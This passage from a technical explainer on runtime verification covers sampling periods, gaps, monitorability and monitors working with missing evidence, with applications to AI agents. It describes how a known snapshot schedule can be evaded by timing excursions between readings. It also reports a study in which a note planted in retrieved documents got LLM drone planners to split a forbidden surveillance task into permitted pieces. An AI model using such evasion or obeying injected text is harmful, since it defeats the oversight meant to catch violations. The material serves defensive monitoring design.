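2. Find the critical instructions, which are those that change a monitored variable, and put each one in a block of its own.
3. Remove the other blocks and add up the times along each route. If several routes connect the same two blocks, keep the shortest.
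4. Take the smallest time on any arrow that leaves a critical block.

One of their examples is a ten-line program that reads a number a. If a is even, the program prints a message and ends. If a is odd, it prints a different message, sets b to a/2 (rounded down), sets c to a/2 + 1, and jumps to the end. Each instruction takes one unit of time, and the monitor has to follow b and c. The program takes one unit to get from setting b to setting c and two more to reach the end, so the longest safe sampling period is one unit.

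A monitor with a longer period can miss a violation. Suppose that b and c both start at 0 and that b must never exceed c. If a is 7, the program sets b to 3 and, one unit later, sets c to 4. In between, b is 3 and c is still 0, which breaks the requirement. A monitor that takes a snapshot every two units may read b and c as 0 and 0, then as 3 and 4, and report no violation.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues proved that a monitor with a safe period gives the same verdicts as one that observes every state, for requirements written in *linear temporal logic* without the operator "next", which refers to the state immediately after the current one. This logic combines statements about individual states using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The proof relies on the snapshots showing every change in the right order, but they do not show how many states lie between two changes. If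 a requirement demands that q become true in the state immediately after p, a snapshot may show that q is now true but not whether it became true immediately or a few steps later. The theorem also compares snapshots only with full observation, and no monitor can decide some requirements even if it observes every state.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can take and evaluate each snapshot within the sampling period, and the program never runs faster than the times in the graph imply. The second condition is fairly easy to meet because processor manufacturers publish the shortest execution times of their instructions. If the program runs more slowly than that, its changes are further apart and the sampling period is still short enough.

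### Longer periods with a history buffer

A safe period can be so short that many snapshots contain nothing new. Bonakdarpour and colleagues found 209,213 redundant snapshots in their tests of one benchmark program, minver. The program took 1.33 times as long to run with the snapshot monitor as with an event-triggered one.

To allow a longer period, they add instructions that save some of the changes in a *history buffer*, which the monitor reads at the next snapshot. In the ten-line program, saving just the change to c lengthens the safe period from one unit to three. From the buffer and the previous snapshot, the monitor can reconstruct the moment when b was 3 and c was still 0, so it detects the violation, though possibly after a delay.

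Saving every change would waste time and memory, so the engineer wants to save as few as possible. But the program must save at least one of any two changes that can follow each other too closely. Choosing the smallest set that covers all such pairs resembles the minimum vertex cover problem, and the researchers used this resemblance to prove that finding the best buffer is NP-complete. No known method efficiently solves all large cases of an NP-complete problem.

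This matters little in practice, because a standard optimisation program took 56 seconds on average to find the best buffers for the benchmark programs. For larger programs, Navabpour, Wu and colleagues tested three faster methods that find nearly optimal buffers, in *Efficient Techniques for Near-optimal Instrumentation in Time-triggered Runtime Verification*. These buffers may save more changes than necessary, but they never cause the monitor to miss one. The methods seemed promising because, in earlier experiments, making the sampling period 100 times longer had increased total memory use by at most 4%.

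The benchmark programs ran on a small circuit board, and the monitor followed the two most heavily used variables in each program. Buffers that made the period 50 or 100 times longer eliminated redundant snapshots. The program lms needed the most memory, but only 636 bytes, and the longer period cut its running time by 57%. Three programs, sqrt, select and qurt, ran faster than with event-triggered monitors. However, lms and insertsort were still slower than with an event-triggered monitor when the period was 50 times longer, because reading the buffer took more time than the less frequent interruptions saved. These experiments measured only the overhead of collecting data, since the monitors did not evaluate any requirements.

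Buffers also weaken the main argument for snapshots in real-time systems, which is that their overhead is predictable, because the monitor has more to read at some snapshots than at others. For the program jfdctint, the overhead of each interruption varied more with a buffered snapshot monitor than with an event-triggered one.

If a loop changes a monitored variable and can repeat any number of times, no fixed buffer is certain to be large enough. Without special treatment of loops, the safe period for the program fibcall did not increase. The researchers therefore ran the programs to estimate the maximum number of repetitions and sized the buffer to fit. But because that estimate comes from testing, a later run with more repetitions could overflow the buffer, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

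### Systems whose timing nobody knows

The calculation needs a minimum time between changes, which the code alone does not always provide. Medhat, Bonakdarpour and colleagues point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Cyber-physical Systems under Timing and Memory Constraints* that when a system reacts to its surroundings, outside events determine how often its variables change. A constant sampling period may be too long when changes come quickly, and the buffer may overflow.

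Their monitor adjusts its period as it runs, to avoid dropping events. A controller uses recent activity to decide when to read the buffer next, and the monitor reads it early if it fills up. In a test on a Bluetooth payment system, the controllers made the intervals between readings 2.4 times as predictable, on average, while using 70% of the buffer. This approach requires a component that records each event as it happens, so only the evaluation takes place at intervals.

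Engineers can still sometimes calculate a safe period when the software includes a neural network. If the pump's software accepts one new rate from the network every 20 milliseconds, 20 milliseconds is a safe period for reading the commanded rate, whatever the network has learned. But the control-flow graph is less informative than it is for ordinary code, where it shows which branches can change a variable. A network may perform the same arithmetic for every input, so the graph doesn't show which inputs lead to a dangerous rate, and the engineer has to treat every cycle as a possible change.

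Engineers usually cannot prove that any sampling period is safe for a language agent, because they have no useful lower limit on the time between changes. The agent's own program may be a short loop that sends text to a model and carries out the actions in the reply, but the time between actions depends on the model, the tools and outside services. One action can also start a script that changes thousands of files in a second, and the agent's control-flow graph does not cover that script. If engineers have some idea of how long a harmful state would last (d), they can still estimate the chance of detecting it as d/T, where T is the sampling period. Recording every action as an event avoids gaps between actions, but a record that contains only "ran a script" does not show what the script did.

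When a system consists of several machines, the sampling period can also be too short. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (Bartocci, 2013) models a design in which each machine reads its own sensors, sends any changes to the others and evaluates the shared requirement before the next round begins. The period must be long enough for all these steps at their slowest. No method can calculate the longest running time of every program, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, but engineers can calculate a safe overestimate for many programs, such as those without infinite loops. If the slowest round of readings takes longer than the shortest time between two changes, no sampling period is safe without a buffer.

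### Estimating what happened in a gap

If a monitor cannot avoid gaps, engineers can estimate the probability that a violation occurred in one. Suppose that three-second breaches of the pump's rate limit begin at random, once every 10,000 seconds on average. The expected number in an hour is 0.36, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%. If all 60 snapshots in that hour are clean, the probability falls only to 29%, because the snapshots would have caught just 5% of the breaches and the expected number of unseen ones is still 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.342.

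*Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes more detailed estimates for monitors that sometimes switch off to save computing power. The estimates use a *hidden Markov model*, which represents the program as moving at random between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. The model contains the probability of each move and the probability that each state produces a given visible event. An algorithm learns these probabilities from complete traces, so someone must first observe the program without gaps.

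If the row vector p gives the current probability of each state, and the matrix A gives the probabilities of moving between states, then the probabilities after k unobserved steps are pAᵏ. Because k is often unknown, the monitor averages over the possible lengths of the gap. When observation resumes, it gives more weight to the states that fit the new events. It also tracks how far each possible sequence of events has progressed towards violating the requirement, and uses this to calculate the probability of a violation.

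The three versions of this method differ in cost:

- The exact calculation often took more than ten times as much computing time as monitoring the events themselves, which defeats the purpose of switching the monitor off.
- Calculating the results in advance and storing them in a table makes the monitor fast, but greater accuracy requires a larger table. Engineers also need to know in advance what kinds of gap will occur.
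- A *particle filter* simulates many possible histories and keeps those that fit the observed events best. Using more simulated histories improves accuracy but takes more time and memory.

Bartocci and Grosu also describe taking a low-overhead reading of part of the program's state at the end of a gap, which can rule out many possible histories.

All these estimates depend on how well the learned model describes the system. If a kind of failure never occurred in the training traces, the model may give it a probability close to zero, and the monitor will then report low risk for any gap in which that failure occurs. The method therefore works best for faults that occur often enough for the algorithm to learn their probabilities.

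### When a failure can choose its moment

The d/T formula assumes that excursions begin at random times. If the snapshot schedule is fixed and known, a person or program can avoid detection by starting an excursion just after one snapshot and ending it before the next. The probability of detecting an excursion shorter than T then falls from d/T to zero, however many times it happens.

Random sampling times restore roughly the original chance. One option is to take one reading at a random moment in each minute. But anyone who notices the reading then knows that the rest of that minute is safe. To avoid this, the monitor can make a new reading equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one took place. If readings are T seconds apart on average, the probability of detecting an excursion of length d is then 1 − e^(−d/T). For short excursions this is almost the same as d/T, but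 long ones are no longer certain to be detected. With T = 60 seconds:

| Length of excursion | Fixed schedule, excursion begins at random | Fixed schedule, excursion timed to avoid it | Random sampling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 59 seconds | 98% | 0% | 63% |
| 180 seconds | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A fixed schedule is therefore at least as good as random times for catching accidental faults. Random times are better against someone who knows the schedule, especially if that person has to act repeatedly. Random readings have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 three-second excursions.

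Computer security researchers have studied this problem in *remote attestation*, which lets a trusted computer check the software on a distant device such as an electricity meter. The trusted computer sends the device a random number. Protected code on the device calculates a short value from this number, a secret key and the contents of the device's program memory. The trusted computer, which also has the key and the correct contents, checks the result. This check is a snapshot because a valid result shows that the memory was correct during the calculation, but not whether someone had changed the program earlier and then restored it.

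*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) proposes a design in which the device measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results until the trusted computer collects them. A temporary change can escape detection if it begins and ends between two measurements, and a change that is recorded goes unreported until the next collection. On average, the latest measurement is half a measurement period old, by the same T/2 argument as for proof tests. The results need no protected storage because software without the key cannot forge them and the trusted computer will detect any that are missing or altered. Carpent and colleagues add that irregular intervals might make temporary changes harder to hide.

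Measuring often enough to catch every temporary change can take most of a processor's time. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small processor that needs 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second, to measure 4 kilobytes of memory. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap between checking something and relying on it.) To be sure of catching any change that lasts a million cycles, the device would have to start a new measurement after less than a million cycles of ordinary work. That leaves less than 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of the processor's time for ordinary work. Random intervals do not help if detection has to be nearly certain, because even the longest interval must then be shorter than the briefest change, and in practice nobody knows how brief that could be.

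A monitor can check the kernel, the core of an operating system, by taking snapshots of its memory. According to a presentation at the SILM Workshop (2022), more frequent snapshots improve the chance of detection but slow the computer down, while random intervals leave detection largely to luck. The presentation describes an alternative, Vigilare, which monitors the computer's operation continuously.

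De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues keep the snapshots but add a small circuit that detects every write to program memory and stores the time of the latest one where software cannot alter it. The device includes this time in its answer to the next challenge. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the trusted computer compares it with the time of the last authorised update. A later time reveals an unauthorised change, even if the original program has since been restored. The record turns a temporary event into a stable property, since "someone has changed this memory since the last update" remains true after the restoration. The interval between attestations then affects only how soon the trusted computer detects the change.

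Many small devices have no reliable clock, so a second version of the circuit stores a challenge instead of a time. At the first attestation after a change, it saves the current challenge and keeps it until the memory changes again. The trusted computer has a record of when it sent each challenge, so it can tell which two attestations the latest change fell between. The stored challenge can also make attestation faster, because the device doesn't have to measure all of its memory again if nothing has changed.

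The circuit is simple enough to verify formally. The researchers used a model checker to prove that software cannot overwrite the record without causing a reset, and that the first version updates the record if and only if the program memory changes. They also proved that the complete method is secure if the underlying attestation system is. These proofs assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. The record covers only program memory, so it does not reveal an attack that alters only the data the program uses.

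## Which requirements can no monitor decide, however often it looks?

Even a monitor that receives every event in a run, in order and without delay, observes only the part of the run that has already happened. For some requirements, that is never enough to reach a verdict, and for others even the whole run would not be enough. Engineers can often identify such requirements from the requirement alone, before they build a monitor.

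### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Both of the pump's requirements are safety properties. "The pump eventually sounds an alarm after a blockage" is a liveness property, even though the patient's safety may depend on it.

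Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program ends.

- P is a safety property if every run that breaks P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

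A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and it is never too late for that to happen.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For a property P, let C be the set of runs whose every finite beginning could still lead to a run that satisfies P. C is a safety property. Let L be the set of all runs except those that are in C but not in P. The runs in both C and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If the sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside C and so are in L.

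A finite trace rules out P exactly when it rules out C, so a monitor can report only violations of the safety part.

### A monitor with three states

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives exact definitions of the verdicts true, false and inconclusive. A *prefix* is the finite part of a run that the monitor has seen so far.

- A prefix is *good* if every infinite continuation satisfies the property. The verdict is "satisfied".
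- A prefix is *bad* if every infinite continuation breaks the property. The verdict is "violated".
- After any other prefix, the verdict is "inconclusive".

The first two verdicts are final, so the monitor can stop once it reaches one of them.

Their main example comes from the programming language C++. Some objects in a C++ program set themselves up before the main part of the program starts, in an order that the language does not fix. If one of them starts a thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel) too early, the thread may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The requirement is that the program starts no thread before it has finished initialising. Bauer and colleagues write this as "not *spawn* until *init*", and the monitor needs three states:

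| Current state | Neither event | *spawn* without *init* | *init* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive (start) | Inconclusive | Violated | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Suppose a program writes a log message, initialises and then starts a thread. The verdicts after these three events are inconclusive, satisfied and satisfied. If the program instead starts the thread right after the log message and initialises last, the verdicts are inconclusive, violated and violated, because the late initialisation does not undo the early start.

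If neither event ever happens, the monitor stays in its first state forever. That endless run breaks the formula, because "until" in this logic requires *init* to happen eventually, though the run is acceptable under the looser English reading. Both readings produce the same three-state monitor, because they disagree only about this endless run.

Software can build such monitors automatically. It constructs one machine that tracks whether the prefix can still lead to a run that satisfies the requirement, and another that tracks whether the prefix can still lead to a run that violates it. While both outcomes are possible, the verdict is inconclusive. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues found that for requirements from real projects it was in the same range as the formula's length.

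### Requirements that never get a verdict

No monitor can decide the requirement that a server eventually answers every request. Whatever has happened so far, the server could still satisfy the requirement by answering all open requests and receiving no more, or break it by receiving one more request and never answering it. The monitor therefore has only one state, "inconclusive".

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks turned this observation into a definition in 2006. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) uses a version in which a property is *monitorable* if every prefix has some finite continuation that leads to a final verdict. A prefix with no such continuation is called *ugly*, and there is no point in monitoring any further after it.

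Such requirements are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from other researchers' survey of specifications, and 43 of those monitors could only return "inconclusive". Bauer proved that deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, so there is no simple way to spot these formulas by their wording.

Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect violations. "The server answers every request within 30 seconds" is a safety property, because 30 seconds without an answer is a bad prefix. Rucco, Tesei and Merelli (2019), in *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems*, call this kind of requirement *bounded liveness*. The monitor needs a clock, since a missing answer produces no event. An answer after 31 seconds violates the new requirement but not the original, which allowed any delay, so someone has to justify the choice of 30 seconds.

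The end of a run can serve the same purpose. If the monitor can detect that a session has closed for good, it can report a violation for any request still open, because that request will never be answered.

Monitorable requirements include all safety properties, and also those that a finite trace can show to be satisfied, such as "the program eventually initialises". Some monitorable requirements belong to neither group. In an example adapted from a formula by Bauer and colleagues, an AI agent may work in a test environment indefinitely, but may use a shared server only if a human review eventually follows. Until that review, it may use nothing else. The monitor reports "satisfied" if a review happens before the agent works anywhere else, and "violated" if the agent works elsewhere first, so the requirement is monitorable. But an agent that stays on the shared server forever without a review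 breaks the requirement, and the monitor never reaches a verdict. Its output is the same for an agent that stays in the test environment forever, which is allowed.

### Monitors that can give up

An unmonitorable requirement may still be worth monitoring for part of a run. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, add a fourth verdict, "give up", which the monitor returns after an ugly prefix. They apply it to a simulated rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. Radiation must stay low until one of two things happens:

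- The rover detects high radiation, in which case it must eventually move to a decontamination zone.
- The rover detects medium radiation, in which case it must keep returning to inspect the tanks, forever.

After a high radiation reading, the monitor waits and reports "satisfied" when the rover moves to the decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it stops without a verdict, because no finite number of inspections can show that the inspections will continue. If anything else happens before either reading, it reports a violation.

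To build such a monitor, software takes the ordinary three-verdict version, checks which inconclusive states have a path to a final verdict, and relabels the others "give up". This takes little time once the ordinary monitor exists. A "give up" verdict frees memory and computing power for the rover's other tasks, and it lets the operator know that the absence of a final verdict is no longer informative. For the simple requirement "the rover always eventually inspects tank 1", the monitor returns "give up" before it receives any events.

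### Requirements that concern several runs

All the requirements so far are properties of single traces. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the term *hyperproperties* for requirements on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Many secrecy rules are hyperproperties.

Suppose a program's public output must not depend on a secret digit. In one run the secret is 7 and the output is 7. This run doesn't show whether the program copied the secret or prints 7 every time. A second run with the same public input can reveal a violation. If the secret is now 4 and the output is 4, and the program makes no random choices, then the output depends on the secret. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k-safety* if k finite traces are always enough to show a violation, so this rule is 2-safety. No number of pairs with equal outputs proves that the program follows the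 rule, because the outputs in the next pair may differ.

A rule against discrimination can have the same form. It can require that a bank's system would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of the other sex and otherwise identical. The bank's log contains the decision about the real applicant, but not the one the system would have made about the hypothetical applicant. Even a log of thousands of decisions may contain no two files that differ only in the applicant's sex.

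The bank can create the missing run by changing the entry in a duplicate of the file, giving it to a second copy of the system and comparing the two decisions. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side, so a monitor can check the copies as if they were one system. However, the comparison covers only the entries that the bank changes. If a first name or an employment gap also indicates the applicant's sex, the system can still treat men and women differently. And if the system chooses its outputs partly at random, as language models usually do, the two decisions may differ by chance, so the bank has to compare frequencies statistically over many runs.

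Requirements on averages over all runs are harder still to monitor. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a mean response time of at most one second across all runs of a system. However slow the observed runs were, enough fast ones could still bring the mean within the limit, so a monitor can never report a final violation. For the same reason, it can never report a final violation of a requirement that men and women have equal approval rates in the long run.

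Hyperproperties can also fail when engineers restrict what a system does. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the first two options, everything the program does was already possible before, but it now reveals the secret every time. This cannot happen with a property of single traces, because removing traces never makes the remaining ones break it.

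For some hyperproperties, no finite set of runs can show either a violation or compliance. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) consider requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that the two match at every moment". They proved that such a requirement is unmonitorable exactly when every state matches some state and at least one state does not match itself. Whatever runs the monitor has seen, the system might also be capable of every other conceivable run, in which case each run has a match and the requirement holds. But all of the system's runs might instead pass through the same state at the same moment, and if that state does not match itself, no run has a match and the requirement is violated.

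A monitor can overcome this limit if it also has information about how the system works. Stucki and colleagues demonstrate this with data minimisation, a principle in European Union data protection law that they interpret as a rule that a program should collect only data it uses. Suppose a benefits program asks for an exact income but checks only whether it is below 20,000 euros. After observing incomes of 11,000 and 12,000 euros, the monitor passes them to a solver that analyses the program's code. The solver searches for values of the other inputs for which these two incomes lead to different results. If it proves that there are none, the program is collecting more detail than it needs, and the monitor reports a violation. The solver cannot always find an answer, so the verdict may still be inconclusive.

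### Stopping a violation and predicting one

A monitor that can report a violation may still be unable to prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider examined monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and halt the program if the step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because their decisions can depend only on the current run so far, not on future steps or other possible runs.

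In one of his examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller may do nothing.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor can report that a server has taken longer than 30 seconds to answer, but halting the server does not prevent the delay, because time continues to pass. Schneider points out that halting works if the limit is a number of execution steps. A monitor that can take its own actions could prevent the delay by sending a standard reply after 29 seconds.

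Engineers who cannot enforce a rule exactly can enforce a stricter one. To stop a program from leaking a secret file, they can forbid it to send any message after reading the file. This stricter rule is a property of single runs, and a monitor with two states can enforce it, but it also blocks harmless messages. The definition of "send" must include every way the program can send data, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hidden deep inside the system. An AI agent that can run its own scripts has especially many ways to send data.

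A monitor can also reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the system. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) observe that engineers almost always know something about the system they monitor, for instance from models made during its design. The monitor ignores continuations that the model rules out and reports a violation as soon as every remaining continuation breaks the requirement. For example, if the pump always delivers at least another 0.01 ml after a command to stop, the monitor can report at 49.995 ml that the pump will break its limit of 50 ml.

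By then the pump's controls can no longer prevent the violation, although a nurse could still do so by clamping the tube. To prevent it with a stop command, the monitor has to act while at least one safe continuation remains, which here means before the volume passes 49.99 ml.

A model of the system can also make an unmonitorable requirement monitorable. Suppose that, in the model, a crashed server never restarts. If the server crashes with a request open, the monitor can then report that "the server eventually answers every request" has been violated. As with a proof, the model has to include everything the real system can do. If it leaves out an automatic restart, the monitor may report a violation even though the server later restarts and answers the request.

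### What a clean log means

For a safety property such as the pump's rate limit, a clean log means only that no violation has occurred so far. For "the server eventually answers every request", even that would say too much, because no log could have contained a violation. The following table applies these distinctions to requirements that people might have for an AI system:

| Requirement | Difficulty for a monitor | A version that a monitor can check |
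|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a backup | None, if the monitor sees every deletion | The same requirement |
| The assistant eventually corrects its mistakes | No finite trace shows a violation | It corrects every mistake that a user reports within a day |
| Sex makes no difference to a loan decision | One run cannot show a violation | The decision stays the same when the bank changes that entry in a copy of the file |
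| Men and women have equal approval rates in the long run | Later decisions can always restore the balance | In each month, the rates differ by at most 5 percentage points |
| The assistant is honest | The trace does not show what the assistant takes to be true | The agent never reports that a test passed when the test log shows a failure |

The versions in the last column are easier to check because they require less, or something different. For example, a chance difference among a few applicants may violate the monthly limit, and the limit permits a steady gap of 4 points.

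A monitor cannot decide whether an assistant is honest from a log of what it writes, however long the log is. A lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false, and the log does not record what the assistant takes to be true. A monitor can compare statements with facts that the log does record, such as test results. Engineers can also run the assistant twice and check whether its answer to a factual question changes when the user appears to want a different one. Neither check would catch an assistant that gives every user the same false answer about something that nobody recorded.

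## What can a monitor conclude when evidence is missing or suppressed?

When reports of events arrive late, out of order or not at all, a monitor can often still prove a violation, but it can confirm compliance only if it can tell that nothing relevant is missing.

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) gives the example of a program that goes through a list item by item and must not step to the next item after changing the list. Suppose the monitor receives the start, loses the next two events, and then receives a change and a step. It can conclude that the program broke the rule, whatever the two lost events were. But if it receives a start, loses one event and then receives a step, it cannot tell whether the program broke the rule, because the lost event may have been a change or just another step.

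Let T be the true trace of events and R the events the monitor received. If nobody forges events, R ⊆ T, so any set of events in R that proves a violation is also in T. The monitor can still miss a violation, because the events that prove it may be in the part of T that never arrived.

This reasoning works only if a finite set of events can establish the violation and no later event can undo it. It does not cover violations that consist of something not happening. If someone must inspect a tank every hour, a report that arrives proves compliance, but if none arrives, the inspection may have been missed or the report may have been lost.

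### Drawing conclusions around a gap

Klaedtke (2024), in *POLÍMON*, presents a monitor that accepts events in any order, and illustrates it with a rule that an agent who issues a ticket must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. The system numbers its events, and event 4 arrives last:

| Event, in order of arrival | Time of event | Issuer | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Alice | None |
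| 2 | 92 ms | Bob | None |
| 3 | 155 ms | Charlie | Alice waited long enough after 0 ms |
| 5 | 180 ms | Bob | Bob broke the rule: his tickets are 88 ms apart |
| 6 | 503 ms | Charlie | Bob waited long enough after 180 ms |
| 4 | 167 ms | Charlie | Charlie broke the rule at 155 ms, but waited long enough after 167 ms |

The monitor can report Bob's violation while event 4 is missing, because nothing in that event could change the result. When event 6 arrives, the received events contain no second ticket from Charlie within 100 ms of his first. The monitor still gives no verdict on Charlie because the missing event could be that second ticket, whereas a monitor that ignored the event numbers would have missed the gap between events 3 and 5 and cleared him.

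In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) give every gap the value "unknown" and calculate with it. For example, "false and unknown" is false, while "true and unknown" is unknown. They proved that filling a gap later never reverses a verdict the monitor has already given. Their monitor can report Bob's violation before event 4 arrives. A simpler design that stores and sorts incoming events before checking them would have to wait for event 4, and would never report the violation if the network had lost that event.

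Accepting events out of order makes a monitor slower. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) reports tests in which an established monitor that requires events in order was up to a thousand times as fast as the paper's own monitor on requirements that involve data such as customer names. Klaedtke's later tool narrowed the difference.

The verdicts also depend on the machines' clocks. Basin and colleagues note that standard software can keep clocks on a local network within about a millisecond of each other, and that engineers can write the requirement to allow for this error. If a machine must acknowledge a request within 100 ms, the monitor can accept any acknowledgement with a timestamp between 1 ms before the request and 101 ms after it.

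Some calculations recover after a gap in the data. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor that adds up values since the last reset. A gap makes the total unknown, but the next reset makes it exact again. The method assumes that the monitor can detect exactly when each gap starts and ends, which an adversary who blocks messages can make difficult.

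### Two runs that look the same

The ticket monitor can postpone a verdict until the missing event arrives, but some monitors must give one at fixed times. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos and colleagues proved a limit on such monitors that applies when a violation can be detected only by combining events from several machines and an adversary can block messages.

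The swarm in their experiments comes from *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026). Three drones and a ground vehicle carry out a simulated surveillance mission, and a language model on each machine plans its actions. The swarm needs approval before it compiles a complete profile of a protected site, which includes coordinates, images, details of communications equipment and access routes.

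An adversary plants a note among the documents that one drone retrieves. The note instructs the swarm to divide the work. Each drone then collects one part, which it is allowed to do, and the four events are a violation only when taken together. A planner that accepts only predefined commands would ignore the note. In tests with seven language models, weaker open models followed it. The strongest refused the instruction when it was stated openly but complied when the attackers reworded it or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

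The theorem concerns three qualities of a monitor:

- It is *sound* if it never gives a false all-clear and never reports a violation that has not happened.
- It is *decisive* if it never answers "unknown".
- It is *available* if it answers by every deadline.

No monitor can have all three in this setting. The proof compares two possible runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the swarm does | Collects all four parts | Collects every part except the images |
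| What the adversary does | Blocks the report about the images | Nothing |
| What the monitor receives | Reports of the other three parts | The same three reports |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

At the deadline, an available and decisive monitor must report either "violation" or "no violation". It has received the same messages in both runs, so it must report the same result in both. "No violation" is a false all-clear in run 1 and "violation" is a false alarm in run 2, so the monitor is not sound in either case.

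The argument works for any violation of this kind. Some set of events proves the violation, but only if none of them is missing. In one run the adversary blocks one of these events, and in the other that event never happens.

The proof needs three assumptions:

1. *The evidence has to travel.* If the events on one machine were enough to prove the violation, a monitor on that machine could decide.
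2. *Messages can take any length of time.* With a known maximum delay, silence beyond it could at least show that something had gone wrong.
3. *The monitor has a deadline.* Without one, it could wait for the missing report, although it would wait forever if the adversary never let the report through.

A monitor that must be sound and punctual therefore needs "unknown" as a third answer. In the previous section, a verdict was inconclusive because the run had not finished, but here the decisive event may already have happened. A monitor that always answered "unknown" would be sound and available but useless, so Kekatos and colleagues also require a monitor to reach the correct definite verdict within a bounded time whenever no event is missing.

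### Accounting for every event

To conclude that no violation has occurred, a monitor must establish that it holds every event the machines have produced. Kekatos and colleagues call a mechanism that checks this an *evidence-completeness detector*. With a perfect detector, a monitor can report any violation its evidence proves, answer "no violation" if nothing is missing, and answer "unknown" otherwise. Checking that each machine is still running is not enough, because an adversary can block a single message from a machine that works normally.

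A monitor can detect some missing events if each machine numbers its own. If event 7 from a machine arrives without event 6, event 6 must exist. This check never raises a false alarm, but it cannot show whether the missing event is late or lost. It also cannot detect the loss of a machine's latest event, because no higher number has arrived, or distinguish a jammed machine from an idle one.

*Beacons* cover these cases. A beacon is a short message that each machine sends at regular intervals, containing the time and the highest event number it has used. If the beacon contains 7 and the monitor has only events 1 to 6, the latest event is missing. If no beacon arrives within a set time, the monitor marks the machine's evidence as unavailable. The monitor needs its own clock, because a timer that advanced only when messages arrived would stop when an adversary jammed the machines.

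A monitor that waits longer before flagging a machine as silent raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect jamming. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues tested three time limits in 300 simulated missions with irregular delays. With a two-second limit, the monitor wrongly flagged a machine as silent about 2.9 times per mission, and with a five-second limit about 0.5 times. With a ten-second limit, it made no such errors but took about nine seconds to detect jamming, compared with about four seconds with the five-second limit.

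Each machine has to send the monitor some message every period. If a machine sends nothing, the monitor cannot tell whether it had something to report, so no sound monitor can rule out a violation that depends on that machine's events. Kekatos and colleagues proved that one beacon per machine per period is enough, however many events the machine produces.

A jammed machine still appears normal until the waiting time runs out. To avoid a false all-clear in the meantime, the monitor timestamps each verdict with the latest time up to which it has complete records from every machine. Suppose at 12:00:10 it has complete records from three machines up to 12:00:09, but from the fourth only up to 12:00:06. It then reports no violation up to 12:00:06. If the fourth machine sends nothing more, the timestamp stops advancing. The verdict remains correct for the period it covers, but anyone who overlooks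 the timestamp may think it describes the present.

Part of this method was already in the system that Basin and colleagues described in 2019, which numbered events and used "alive" messages with a time and a sequence number. Their monitor gave a verdict only if it would hold however the gaps were filled. Kekatos and colleagues add a proof that a punctual monitor must sometimes abstain, the minimum required for an all-clear, and an analysis of what happens when part of the monitoring system is destroyed.

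Software that processes large streams of data uses a similar date, called a *watermark*. *One SQL to Rule Them All* (2019) defines it as the system's estimate of the time up to which its input is complete. *Aion* (2020) calls a watermark "always a best guess", because events from before that time can still arrive. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), the stream processors Spark and Flink ignore events that arrive too late, which can make the result incorrect. In the ticket example, if the watermark passed 255 ms before event 4 arrived, the monitor would wrongly clear Charlie. Numbers and beacons avoid this error because the monitored system reports how many events it has produced.

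### Machines that leave or are destroyed

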